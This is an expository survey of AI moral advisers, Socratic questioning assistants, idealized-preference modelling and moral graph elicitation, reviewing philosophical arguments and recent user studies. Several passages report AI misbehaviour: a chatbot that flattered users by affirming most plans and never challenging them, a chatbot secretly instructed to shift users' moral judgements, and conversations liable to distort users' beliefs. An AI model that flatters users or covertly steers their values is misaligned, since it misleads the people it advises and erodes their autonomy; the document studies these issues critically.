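The preference for human advisers can reverse when people have a real conversation with the adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others did not discuss it. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and rational than the human advisers. The comparison gives the AI an advantage, because the human advisers were strangers rather than trained experts like those in Myers and Everett's work, and they wrote 65 words on average while the chatbot wrote 525.

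The AI was also more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with its user at the expense of good advice. It affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers, and never challenged a plan outright. When asked directly how to split the £97, with no user to advise, the same model gave it all to charity 20 times out of 20. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was about £37, close to the human advisers' £36. Final donations did not differ reliably between the three groups. It is hard to tell whether an adviser is fitting its advice to the user's values or to what the user already planned to do.

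### Bad values and unsettled questions

A selfish or cruel person could use an obedient adviser to act on those traits more efficiently. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of moral experts would choose and that no user could switch off. The adviser would refuse to help with killing or stealing, for example. They accept that this would make it useless in the rare cases where stealing is justified, such as to save someone from starving, but think people would be no worse off than without it.

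Filters could block the worst requests, but much wrongdoing is legal and ordinary. A landlord who asks how to get the most rent from a desperate tenant breaks no rule against theft. Giubilini and Savulescu hope the adviser would also point out the consequences for the tenant and suggest other values to consider. That would help, but the adviser would no longer just apply the user's principles. Somebody would have to choose which other values it suggested, just as somebody has to choose the experts for the filters.

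The philosophers Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels object to the idea of a moral oracle because it treats moral questions as if the answers already existed and a machine only had to look them up. Conditional advice partly avoids this, since it covers only what follows from Flora's principles. But it still assumes her principles are settled before she asks. Lang, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, discusses hard choices, in which neither option is better overall and people partly decide who they are by choosing. Someone torn between careers in law and botany may face such a choice. An adviser could remind them of what they used to care about, but ranking the two careers would give a false impression of precision.

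### Believing something because the adviser said so

When a physicist says there are more than four phases of matter, most of us believe it without checking, and nobody objects. Yet it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so, which philosophers call moral deference. Critics such as Alison Hills argue that people who defer may hold the right view without understanding why it is right, which leaves them badly prepared to judge new cases.

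The usual view is that an adviser should give reasons so that users can judge for themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people use those reasons. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Advice shifted people's answers about equally whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or a philosopher, even though they considered the philosopher more reliable.

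In a second experiment, some participants first used a chatbot that the researchers had told to give useless advice. It told one of them to handle lazy teammates with daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Its later advice about the moral dilemma influenced participants as much as a competent chatbot's did. In a third experiment, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People therefore seem to have checked only whether the advice looked good enough, rather than ignoring the source and weighing the arguments.

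Giving reasons is therefore not enough to prevent deference. How much this matters depends on what the user takes on trust. If Flora accepts the adviser's figures on carbon emissions, she is trusting it as we all trust physicists, but if she also lets it decide how much a chicken's suffering matters, she is deferring about morality. An adviser could avoid this by stating the facts outright and asking her to decide how much weight to give them.

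### Deskilling, dependence and delegation

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 that technology could cause moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. Drivers who always follow a navigation system may never learn their way around a city. Similarly, someone who always consults an AI adviser may become worse at noticing that a friend is hurt or that a promise is at stake, and may not realise this until the adviser is unavailable or wrong. In the Nautilus interview *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda shared this worry about advisers that recommend a course of action, and thought children needed particular protection because their autonomy is still developing.

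Giubilini and Savulescu expect the opposite, that an adviser would help users grow by suggesting ethical considerations they had missed. Both outcomes are plausible. If an adviser reminds Flora to think of her grandmother's feelings before refusing her grandmother's grilled chicken, Flora might remember to do so herself next time, or she might learn to rely on the reminder. To find out, researchers would have to take the adviser away after some months and test its users without it, which the experiments on trust and persuasion don't do.

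Conversation records give some idea of how often people hand over their judgement to chatbots. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and reported in early 2026 that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In some of these, users asked Claude to rule on whether a partner was in the wrong, or sent messages it had drafted word for word. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. Because so many people use chatbots, even one in a thousand could mean a large number of conversations. The study could not follow users after they closed the chat, so it measured the potential for harm more than harm itself.

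When people delegate to an AI, it also carries out the act. In experiments published in Nature in 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they told a machine how to report by setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. Setting the goal towards profit let them gain from a lie without telling one or asking for one. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, about three quarters were honest. This counts in favour of advisers that make users state their principles openly, and against giving an AI agent a vague aim without asking how it achieves it.

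## AI systems that ask questions instead of giving advice

A Socratic assistant is an AI system that questions its user's moral reasoning and leaves the conclusion to the user. The philosophers Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed the idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* because they thought an adviser like Flora's would teach her little. She tells the program her values once and then only accepts or rejects its results. Without the program, she would choose no better than before, and she would have had little reason to ask whether 50 percent was the right weight for animals.

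The assistant is modelled on the Socrates of Plato's dialogues, who compares himself to a midwife because he helps other people give birth to their own ideas. The user proposes a solution first and makes the decision at the end. In between, the assistant checks the facts behind the user's judgement, asks what the key words mean, looks for faults in the logic, and compares the conclusion with ethical theories and common opinion. It also warns when the user is too tired or hungry to think well, and helps plan how to carry out the decision.

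Lara and Deckers point to older teaching programs that worked in a similar way. One presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who wanted doctors to stop his painful treatment. It asked students whether the doctors should comply, showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and medical staff, and then asked again.

### One dilemma, question by question

Suppose Anna consults such an assistant about the money she promised her brother for a holiday. She starts with her own answer, that he should have the holiday because promises should be kept.

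"You broke a promise to help the injured stranger," the assistant replies. "What makes this one different?" Anna says that the stranger was right in front of her. The assistant asks why that matters. After some thought, she says that nobody else was on the road to help, but plenty of other people can give to the charity.

That is a claim about facts, so the assistant looks it up and tells her that the charity ran out of money last year and had to leave out a third of the districts that asked for help. Anna had assumed that somebody else would pay. She then gives another reason, that she doesn't owe strangers anything. The assistant asks, "Do you mean that helping would be good but you may refuse, or that you have no reason to help at all?" Anna says she means the first.

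Next the assistant asks her to picture telling her brother that the money is gone, and then to picture the child's parents learning what she spent it on. She finds both hard to bear. The assistant mentions that most people think it is acceptable to put family first, and that some philosophers disagree. It then points out that it is nearly one in the morning and asks whether she wants to decide now.

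Anna waits until Saturday. She decides to ask her brother whether he would accept a cheaper trip, so that she can give the rest to the charity. The assistant asks when she will phone him.

### Why questions might respect autonomy

Lara (2021) later defended the proposal on grounds of autonomy in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. In Lara's view, autonomous people have thought about and accepted their values, and have enough self-control to act on them. A drug that makes someone more altruistic changes their attitudes without involving their reasoning, even if they consented to take it. The change may also be too sudden to fit their sense of who they are. Lara cites patients who struggled to accept a new self-image after deep brain stimulation.

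He has a similar objection to many nudges, which make people more likely to choose one option by changing how the choice is presented. An AI system could make nudges powerful and hard to notice by tailoring them to each user's past behaviour. A Socratic assistant makes users do their own reasoning, whereas an adviser that recommends an option does it for them, even though they remain free to refuse.

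The argument is fairly strong against ordinary drugs, and the experiments in which people followed a chatbot's advice without weighing its reasons support Lara's worry about advisers. But his definition of autonomy also includes self-control, which the assistant does less to improve. Lara and Deckers concede that it cannot directly correct a weak will or an overpowering emotion. They hope that virtual reality could make distant people's lives more vivid, and that people will feel more bound by conclusions they reached themselves. But the ethics professors who condemned eating meat and ate it anyway had also reached their own conclusions. A drug that reliably reduced impulsiveness might improve self-control more than the assistant's questions would. Lara accepts that such a drug is conceivable but thinks it is a long way off.

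A human teacher could ask the same questions, but Lara thinks software would be more patient, better informed and available at any hour. In 2021 he considered people much quicker in conversation, an advantage they have since largely lost. He and Deckers had suggested giving the assistant a personality like the user's to win trust, but two years later he didn't want it to look human or imitate emotion, because users who grew attached to it would be more dependent on it and easier to manipulate.

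### Mentors, opponents and guardian angels

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree that users should do their own thinking, but find Lara's assistant too bland. They argue that the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors, each trained on a different tradition, that argue with the user and with one another. A virtual Confucius might ask Anna what a sister owes her brother, and a utilitarian mentor might ask why a child should die for a holiday.

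They think moral ideas have always developed through this kind of argument, much as scientists with rival hypotheses expose each other's mistakes. They admit that having many competing views could make moral improvement harder, but reply that making things harder is a philosopher's job. They would judge success by how clearly, cogently and sensitively someone takes part in moral conversation, which tests judgement rather than conduct.

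Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, built CONSIDER, a prototype that argues against its user on subjects so bitterly disputed that people avoid them, such as abortion, immigration and war. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent then draws out what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct. A second agent uses the summary to create an opponent with core values and points it will not concede. A third argues from that position and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Other agents then analyse the conversation and tell the user where the two sides agreed and how much humility the user showed. Creating the opponent in advance is meant to stop it drifting towards the user's views, as chatbots tend to do.

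The reasoning comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even if it is completely wrong, arguing with it helps people understand their own view better. None of these benefits requires the two sides to move closer together. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise tools that count a move towards the centre of an opinion scale as a success, since users may shift only because they are tired or deferring to the machine.

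Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026. They worried that users might treat it as a contest to win, become more entrenched in their views, or start to prefer arguing with software to talking with people. Nobody has yet measured whether it clarifies users' values. The humility score is questionable, since an abolitionist arguing with a defender of slavery would have had good reason not to be humble about whether slavery was wrong.

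*Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes two tools meant for everyday decisions. The first, "reflection scaffolding", is an AI coach that learns about its user from journals, voice notes and a calendar. It lets the user do most of the talking, asks a question when one might help, and tries to separate what the user wants from what they think they should want. It then helps them plan small experiments and checks how these went.

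The second, a "guardian angel", runs all the time alongside the user's email, messages and documents. It looks for signs that the user is about to do something risky or unkind, or is too tired or rushed to decide well. Depending on how serious the problem seems, it does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a question or gives an explicit warning. A simple version would detect a furious email and suggest sending it later.

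Of these designs, the guardian angel comes closest to helping with motivation, because it appears when someone is about to act. If Anna had settled on the charity, it could remind her of that decision just as she was about to pay for her brother's flights. But it would have to read nearly everything she wrote. It would also judge her choices by whether she would endorse them later, and Forethought notes that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world.

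### What the user studies measured

The best-controlled experiment concerned personal decisions, not specifically moral ones. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people facing a major choice, such as whether to buy a home, have a child or end a relationship. Each person wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked for at least ten turns with one of two AI agents, assigned at random. Both agents used the same language model, only asked questions, and aimed to broaden and deepen the person's thinking. Only one of them, also called Reflecti-Mate, kept a running score of what the person had said.

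It sorted thoughts mainly into internal (feelings and values), external (facts and circumstances) and experiential (past events). Each thought earned one point, plus one for every supporting detail. For example, a woman thinking of moving abroad might write three external thoughts with two details between them, and one internal thought with none. She would score 5 for external, 1 for internal and 0 for experiential. The agent would ask about past experience to broaden her thinking, and would go back to her single internal thought to deepen it.

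Among Reflecti-Mate's users, 72 percent agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent of the other agent's users. The two groups were about equally likely to say that the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts (72 and 79 percent). Reflecti-Mate's users also used a more even mix of analytical, emotional and intuitive words, which is not surprising because some of its scripted questions asked directly about emotions and gut feelings. The participants did not have to reach a decision, so the experiment cannot show whether either agent helped them choose better.

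*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) reports a much smaller study of CASELy, a chatbot that asks students about situations from academic life and does not give them advice. The paper calls the study a randomized controlled pilot, but it had only four participants, three who talked with the chatbot and one who did not. On a user-experience scale from −3 to 3, the three gave an average of 1.5 and the fourth gave 0. One person is too few for a control group, and the scale measures how much people liked the chatbot, not how well they reasoned with it. One student said the chatbot tells you that you are thinking correctly whether or not you are. The paper lists this remark as evidence that the chatbot does not flatter users, though the remark seems to suggest the opposite.

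*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing Volkman and Gabriels's idea. The researchers divided 45 science and engineering students into groups of three and added three AI participants to each, one concerned with care, one with duty and one with practicality. Another AI agent chaired the discussion. For about an hour, the groups discussed a smart lens with a tiny camera for recording memories. They listed the people it might affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's viewpoints, picked out the main problems and proposed solutions.

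Afterwards, the students' ratings of their own awareness of ethical issues had risen by d = 1.43, and of their reasoning about consequences by d = 1.28. Cohen's d expresses a change in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the study had no control group, so an hour of discussion without AI might have raised the ratings as much. The students also rated themselves immediately after discussing how product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups. One of the statements they rated was that they were aware of this, which would have been hard to deny so soon after the discussion.

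The students rated the AI participants below their human peers for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence. They complained that the agents accepted almost everything, whatever their assigned moral outlook. Even so, the students addressed 59 of their 74 questions, about 80 percent, to the AI participants. If they had spread their questions evenly over the three agents and two other students, the share would have been 60 percent. They found it less awkward to challenge software. This may help shy students, but it could also weaken the influence of classmates, which seemed to matter in the classes on eating meat. More encouragingly, one student reported looking for solutions while wondering whether the care-minded agent would be satisfied with them, which is much the same effect a good mentor has.

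None of these three studies recorded participants' moral decisions or later behavior, and none compared an assistant that asks questions with an adviser or a plain article.

### Can questions be neutral?

Lara says his assistant would be neutral about moral values and follow only rules of good reasoning, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for facts. Like reflective equilibrium, such rules might not change a consistent bigot's views, but Lara thinks they are demanding enough to exclude many widely accepted positions.

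But some of Lara's rules already favor particular moral views. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to challenge anyone who appeals to both general happiness and respect for persons, and to ask for a higher principle that reconciles the two. Many philosophers think no such principle exists. Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that considers everyone's interests equally, which favors the distant child over Anna's brother before the conversation begins. One sample question in the original proposal is whether the user knows that a value is uncommon. This question could wrongly cast doubt on values such as early opposition to slavery.

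Even a fairly worded question steers people, because asking it means leaving out other questions. Anna's assistant mostly pressed her to justify keeping her promise. If it had asked whether her brother had turned down other plans because of her offer, or whether he could trust her again, she might have paid for the whole holiday.

Tarvirdians and colleagues found evidence of such steering. They told their comparison agent to be neutral and non-leading, and to help people use head, heart and gut. Its users still moved towards analytical language, including those who began by writing mostly about their feelings. A designer could also steer people on purpose. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot had hidden instructions to make users' moral judgements stricter or more lenient.

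These systems therefore can't be completely neutral, but developers can make them steer users less and make the steering easier to see. They could publish the rules for choosing questions and test whether similar users reach different conclusions when given different versions of the system. Volkman and Gabriels's mentors at least have obvious biases, though someone still has to choose the mentors.

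### Who would use these tools?

When Nautilus interviewed Lara, nobody had developed his assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted him. Today anyone can get something similar by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask questions and not give advice. But few people may want to, which is the harder problem. Lara accepts that his assistant would appeal mainly to people who already believe in examining their lives. In Tarvirdians and colleagues' experiment, ten participants either were frustrated that the agent only asked questions or said they had expected advice.

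Forethought expects that some of the people who would gain most from reflection will be among the least likely to try it, because their fixed beliefs make it hard to start. It is particularly concerned about decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots could affect everyone. It suggests starting with users who feel a strong need for these tools, such as firms that want to prevent expensive errors, and building them into software people already use. It also thinks the tools will sell better if they are described as "catching silly mistakes" rather than "enhancing human judgement".

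This could work, but it might also change what the tools are for. A bank that buys guardian angels for its traders wants to protect itself. Software that stops a reckless trade may do nothing about a profitable one that harms other people.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest building structured disagreement into general-purpose assistants that begins when someone raises a contested moral subject. This would reach many people who would never look for such a tool. But someone who wants help with a letter about abortion may not want the assistant to argue with them, so it should ask first. Universities are another route. Seo and colleagues designed their exercise to fit into a single class, where it could include students who would not have volunteered. None of these approaches is likely to reach someone who wants to commit bioterrorism.

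## Estimating what people would want after ideal reflection

Working with a Socratic assistant takes time and patience, and many people have little of either. Some philosophers and AI researchers would rather estimate where a person's reflection would lead than guide the person through it. They are looking for idealized preferences, or what someone would want with full information, clear reasoning and enough time to reflect.

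Flora's lunch shows how idealized preferences differ from other kinds. When she says that animals should count for 50 percent of her choice, that is a stated preference. Her usual orders, which follow taste, show her revealed preference. The AI adviser picks the quinoa by applying the weights she gave it. Her idealized preference depends on the weights she would settle on if she had visited the farms, read the research on whether fish feel pain and thought it all over without hurry. She might end up giving animals 70 percent, or only 10. Nobody can observe those weights, so anyone who wants to use them has to estimate them.

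### Advice from a better-informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. His aversion is irrational in Brandt's sense if thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite would cure him, and rational if it would persist, even if it looks odd to other people.

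In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed person would want for their actual self. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. The two versions of a person can have different needs. For example, a fully informed Lonnie would not need a doctor, but he would want the actual Lonnie to see one.

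Michael Smith applied this idea to reasons for action in general. He imagined a squash player who has just lost badly and is angry enough to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm, fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But that version would advise the angry player to leave the court at once, because he might lose control if he went near his opponent. Smith also expected fully rational people to end up with the same desires. If he was right, idealized preferences could settle moral disputes as well as determine what is best for each person.

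### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He was looking for a goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He distrusted short lists of moral principles because programmers would leave out much of what people care about and might be unable to correct the mistake later.

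Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together.

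Three measures would tell the AI how far to trust its estimate. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, but not by simple majority. A weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. (Within two days Yudkowsky had doubts about building in the rules on agreement from the start, since they might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.)

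This describes what to work out without saying how. Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation "something complicated" and leaves it to an AI with detailed knowledge of people's minds. He also saw that the result would be hard to check. Americans of 1800 would have found much of life in 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress, so a wiser future would probably horrify people today. Giving them a veto might block real improvements, but without one, nobody could stop a disastrous error. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but did not decide whether the plan needed one.

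Yudkowsky proposed a much stricter limit for people dealing with each other. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes further than Fred would readily accept, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky's reasons were that people guess unreliably about what others would want and are strongly tempted to run other people's lives. Today's AI systems also make unreliable guesses about people, so the same limit seems right for them.

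### Correcting judgements about kidneys

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a program that would predict what a transplant surgeon would decide if well informed, clear-headed and impartial. One surgeon told the two philosophers about a phone call at three in the morning. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon, half asleep and without any charts, had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney.

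Researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should affect the choice between them and which should not. They edit the list and test it on new participants. In early surveys, most people said that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about whether criminal records and dependent children should count. Participants then choose between pairs of imaginary patients for whom these considerations conflict, or toss a coin if they see no important difference. A machine learning program then finds the model that best predicts each person's choices.

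A simple model of this kind gives every feature a weight. Suppose a surgeon's choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent child and −0.3 for each daily drink before diagnosis. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but had four drinks a day. B did not drink and has one child. A's score relative to B is

10 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.7.

The model turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which gives a 33 percent chance that the surgeon will choose A.

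To correct for ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices changed. Suppose people who learn more about the causes of kidney disease give each drink a weight of only −0.05. A's score rises to 0.3 and the probability to 57 percent, so the corrected model now favours A. (All these weights are invented.)

Researchers would look for confusion by varying the number of facts they show about each patient. If someone gives drinking a large weight when they see nine facts but not when they see three, they may be overwhelmed, or they may think drinking matters only in combination with something else. To reduce bias, researchers would hide facts such as race. Because a postcode can reveal race, they would also compare how often the model chose black and white patients who were otherwise alike. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have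 not tested all these corrections.

The surgeon would still decide, but would have a reason to stop and think if the program's answer differed. This use is sensible, and the standards are fairly uncontroversial for a surgeon, who should not favour a patient for being likeable. They are harder to apply elsewhere. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards family and friends as a bias, so their program, like Lara's assistant, would be weighted against Anna's brother from the start. They defend this by saying that they apply only standards people already accept. That defence works for race, where most of their participants agreed, but not for disputed standards, or for a prejudice that most people share without recognising it.

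### Are people's judgements steady enough to model?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier project that used people's judgements to design a way of breaking ties in kidney exchanges. In two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, the researchers tested whether people give the same answer when asked again. They showed participants some of the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Participants departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18 percent of the time on controversial pairs, and less than 1 percent of the time on the uncontroversial pairs in the second experiment.

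This limits how accurate any model can be. If someone departs from their usual choice 15 percent of the time, a program that always predicts their usual choice will still get 15 percent of their answers wrong. And the difficult cases are the ones where a surgeon would want help.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment on why people's answers change, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who took part. Some relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would be a reason to give their early answers more weight, or they may have been working out what they really cared about, which would be a reason to favour the later ones. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. For people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, one type of model had an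 error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable people. The researchers concluded that genuine moral learning cannot be identified from choices alone, and that participants also need to give their reasons.

Interviews show those reasons more clearly. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) talked with 20 members of the public about similar cases. Half used rules that a simple set of weights would miss, such as ignoring a factor until it passed some threshold. Four changed their minds during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

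These three studies tested the moral judgements that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's program would start from, not the corrections it would make to them. They suggest that the program should give a range of likely judgements, with the reasons for each, and indicate when the person has no settled view to predict.

### Asking which values are wiser

Moral graph elicitation relies less on prediction because it asks people to judge changes in values for themselves. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used it to find a set of values for training chatbots. Their 500 participants were Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

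Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how the chatbot should respond. If the participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about a real choice they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct, and merged cards that expressed the same value.

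Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. In the homework case, participants judged it wiser to spark a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because curiosity better served the same goal of achievement. They found no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family life, which are different goods.

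The result is a "moral graph", a network with values as points and arrows leading from each value to the ones people judged wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues scored the values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If some people judge B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, part of A's support goes to C even if nobody compared A with C.

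Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value ended up in a fair position. In the abortion case, the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method finds relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, though one value in one case is weak evidence.

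The votes may partly reflect GPT-4's storytelling. GPT-4 was told to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally good stories in the opposite direction and seeing whether participants approved of those too.

One published interview is also troubling. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 wrote her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, and she agreed to it only for fellow Christians. But the graph was meant to guide a chatbot's behaviour towards everyone, and the winning value in her part of it concerned a person's own relationship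 with their faith. The interview made her view easier to reconcile with other people's partly by setting aside her disagreements with them.

The graph still has an advantage over Yudkowsky's plan, since anyone can look up an arrow and see what people compared. But it is limited to what its participants can judge, and its creators acknowledge that it may do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise.

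### Can one mind compare every life?

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed self is possible. Suppose a young woman is choosing between life in a convent and a life of travel. To compare them properly, her ideal self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But a nun who entered at eighteen experiences the convent partly as someone who has never known anything else, and someone who remembers thirty years of travel cannot experience it that way. Sobel considered letting the ideal self live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that anyone could go through this and still be a reliable judge. Rosati added that a person able to appreciate so many different lives might be so unlike the young woman that it is unclear why she should follow their advice.

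One reply is that good descriptions are often enough. People don't need to have had cholera to know they would rather avoid it. Another is that most decisions are missing only a few facts, as Lonnie's was. These replies defend modest corrections, including most of those for the surgeon, but they don't defend the idea of an ideal self who has taken in everything. That idea matters most in Yudkowsky's plan, where the AI would extrapolate whole lives and societies.

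### When the order of the arguments decides the answer

Even if a person could take in everything relevant, reflection might not lead to a single result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealize someone, which may lead to different values, and that nothing makes one way the correct one.

Two arguments are enough to create the problem. Suppose Tom's concern for animals is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument A persuades only people whose concern is at least 0.3, and raises it by 0.3. Argument B persuades only people whose concern is below 0.5, and lowers it by 0.2.

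| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7, because B persuades only someone below 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2, because A persuades only someone at 0.3 or above |

Tom hears the same two arguments in both orders, and nobody lies to him or leaves anything out. Hearing the rejected argument again doesn't help, because he still rejects B at 0.7 and A at 0.2. Neither order gives a neutral answer that could show the other to be mistaken. The average of the two results is 0.45, but from there A would move him to 0.75 and B to 0.25. If he could absorb both arguments at once and add up their effects, he would reach 0.5, but that is only the result of a third procedure.

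Whoever sets the order therefore chooses Tom's considered view for him, and he may never notice. People who start below 0.3 end up less concerned about animals in either order, and people who start at 0.5 or above end up more concerned. The order determines the outcome for everyone in between. If 40 percent of a town starts below 0.3, 25 percent in between and 35 percent at 0.5 or above, then putting A first leaves 60 percent of the town more concerned than before, and putting B first leaves 65 percent less concerned.

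A defender of idealization could answer that Tom isn't reasoning ideally, because a good reasoner judges an argument on its merits and not by when it arrived. If Tom rejects A at 0.2 out of stubbornness, more reflection should correct that. But he may reject it because he cares too little about animals at that point to find its premises important. To tell stubbornness from judgement, the designer needs a standard of good reasoning, and people with different values may dispute that standard too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to correct for the effects of wording and order by predicting what people would judge after seeing a case presented both ways. That works only if people reach the same judgement whichever version they see first, and Tom doesn't.

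A better response is to run the estimate with many orders and publish all the results. If Tom reached roughly the same view every time, he would have some reason to trust it. Where the results differ, the system should show him the differences and leave the choice to him, much as Yudkowsky wanted his AI to keep options open where people's wishes were unpredictable. Carlsmith similarly concludes that people partly create their values rather than just discover them, though they can still make mistakes by their own standards and can decide how much authority to give different kinds of reflection.

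### A forecast is not a conclusion

Suppose a program tells Anna there is an 85 percent chance that she would give the holiday money to charity after ideal reflection. Even if the forecast is accurate, she has not weighed the choice herself, and accepting it would be moral deference, this time to an imaginary version of herself. The medical ethics paper *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) holds that accuracy is only one of two goals a good decision has to meet. The forecast also would not motivate Anna to act on it.

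The best reply is that reflection is sometimes impossible. The surgeon has only minutes, and an unconscious patient cannot reflect, so a forecast may be better than a tired person's guess. When there is more time, the program could show Anna which facts it predicts would change her mind, and she could examine them and reach her own view.

Researchers could test such forecasts, at least over short periods. They could predict what each participant will conclude, give the participants a week with good information and people to talk to, and then compare the predictions with the participants' actual conclusions. They would have to vary the order of the arguments. They would also have to keep the predictions secret until the end, because participants who hear a prediction may adopt it.

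## AI-assisted deliberation in groups

A group can decide badly even when every member reflects carefully. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American agencies each held clues to the plot, but they were so reluctant to share information that none had a complete view of it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how groups fail. A wiser analyst in one agency would still have lacked the other agencies' clues. Cabinets, military staffs and company boards make many of the decisions that could end in catastrophe, so tools for individuals can solve only part of the problem.

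### Deliberation, polling, bargaining and voting

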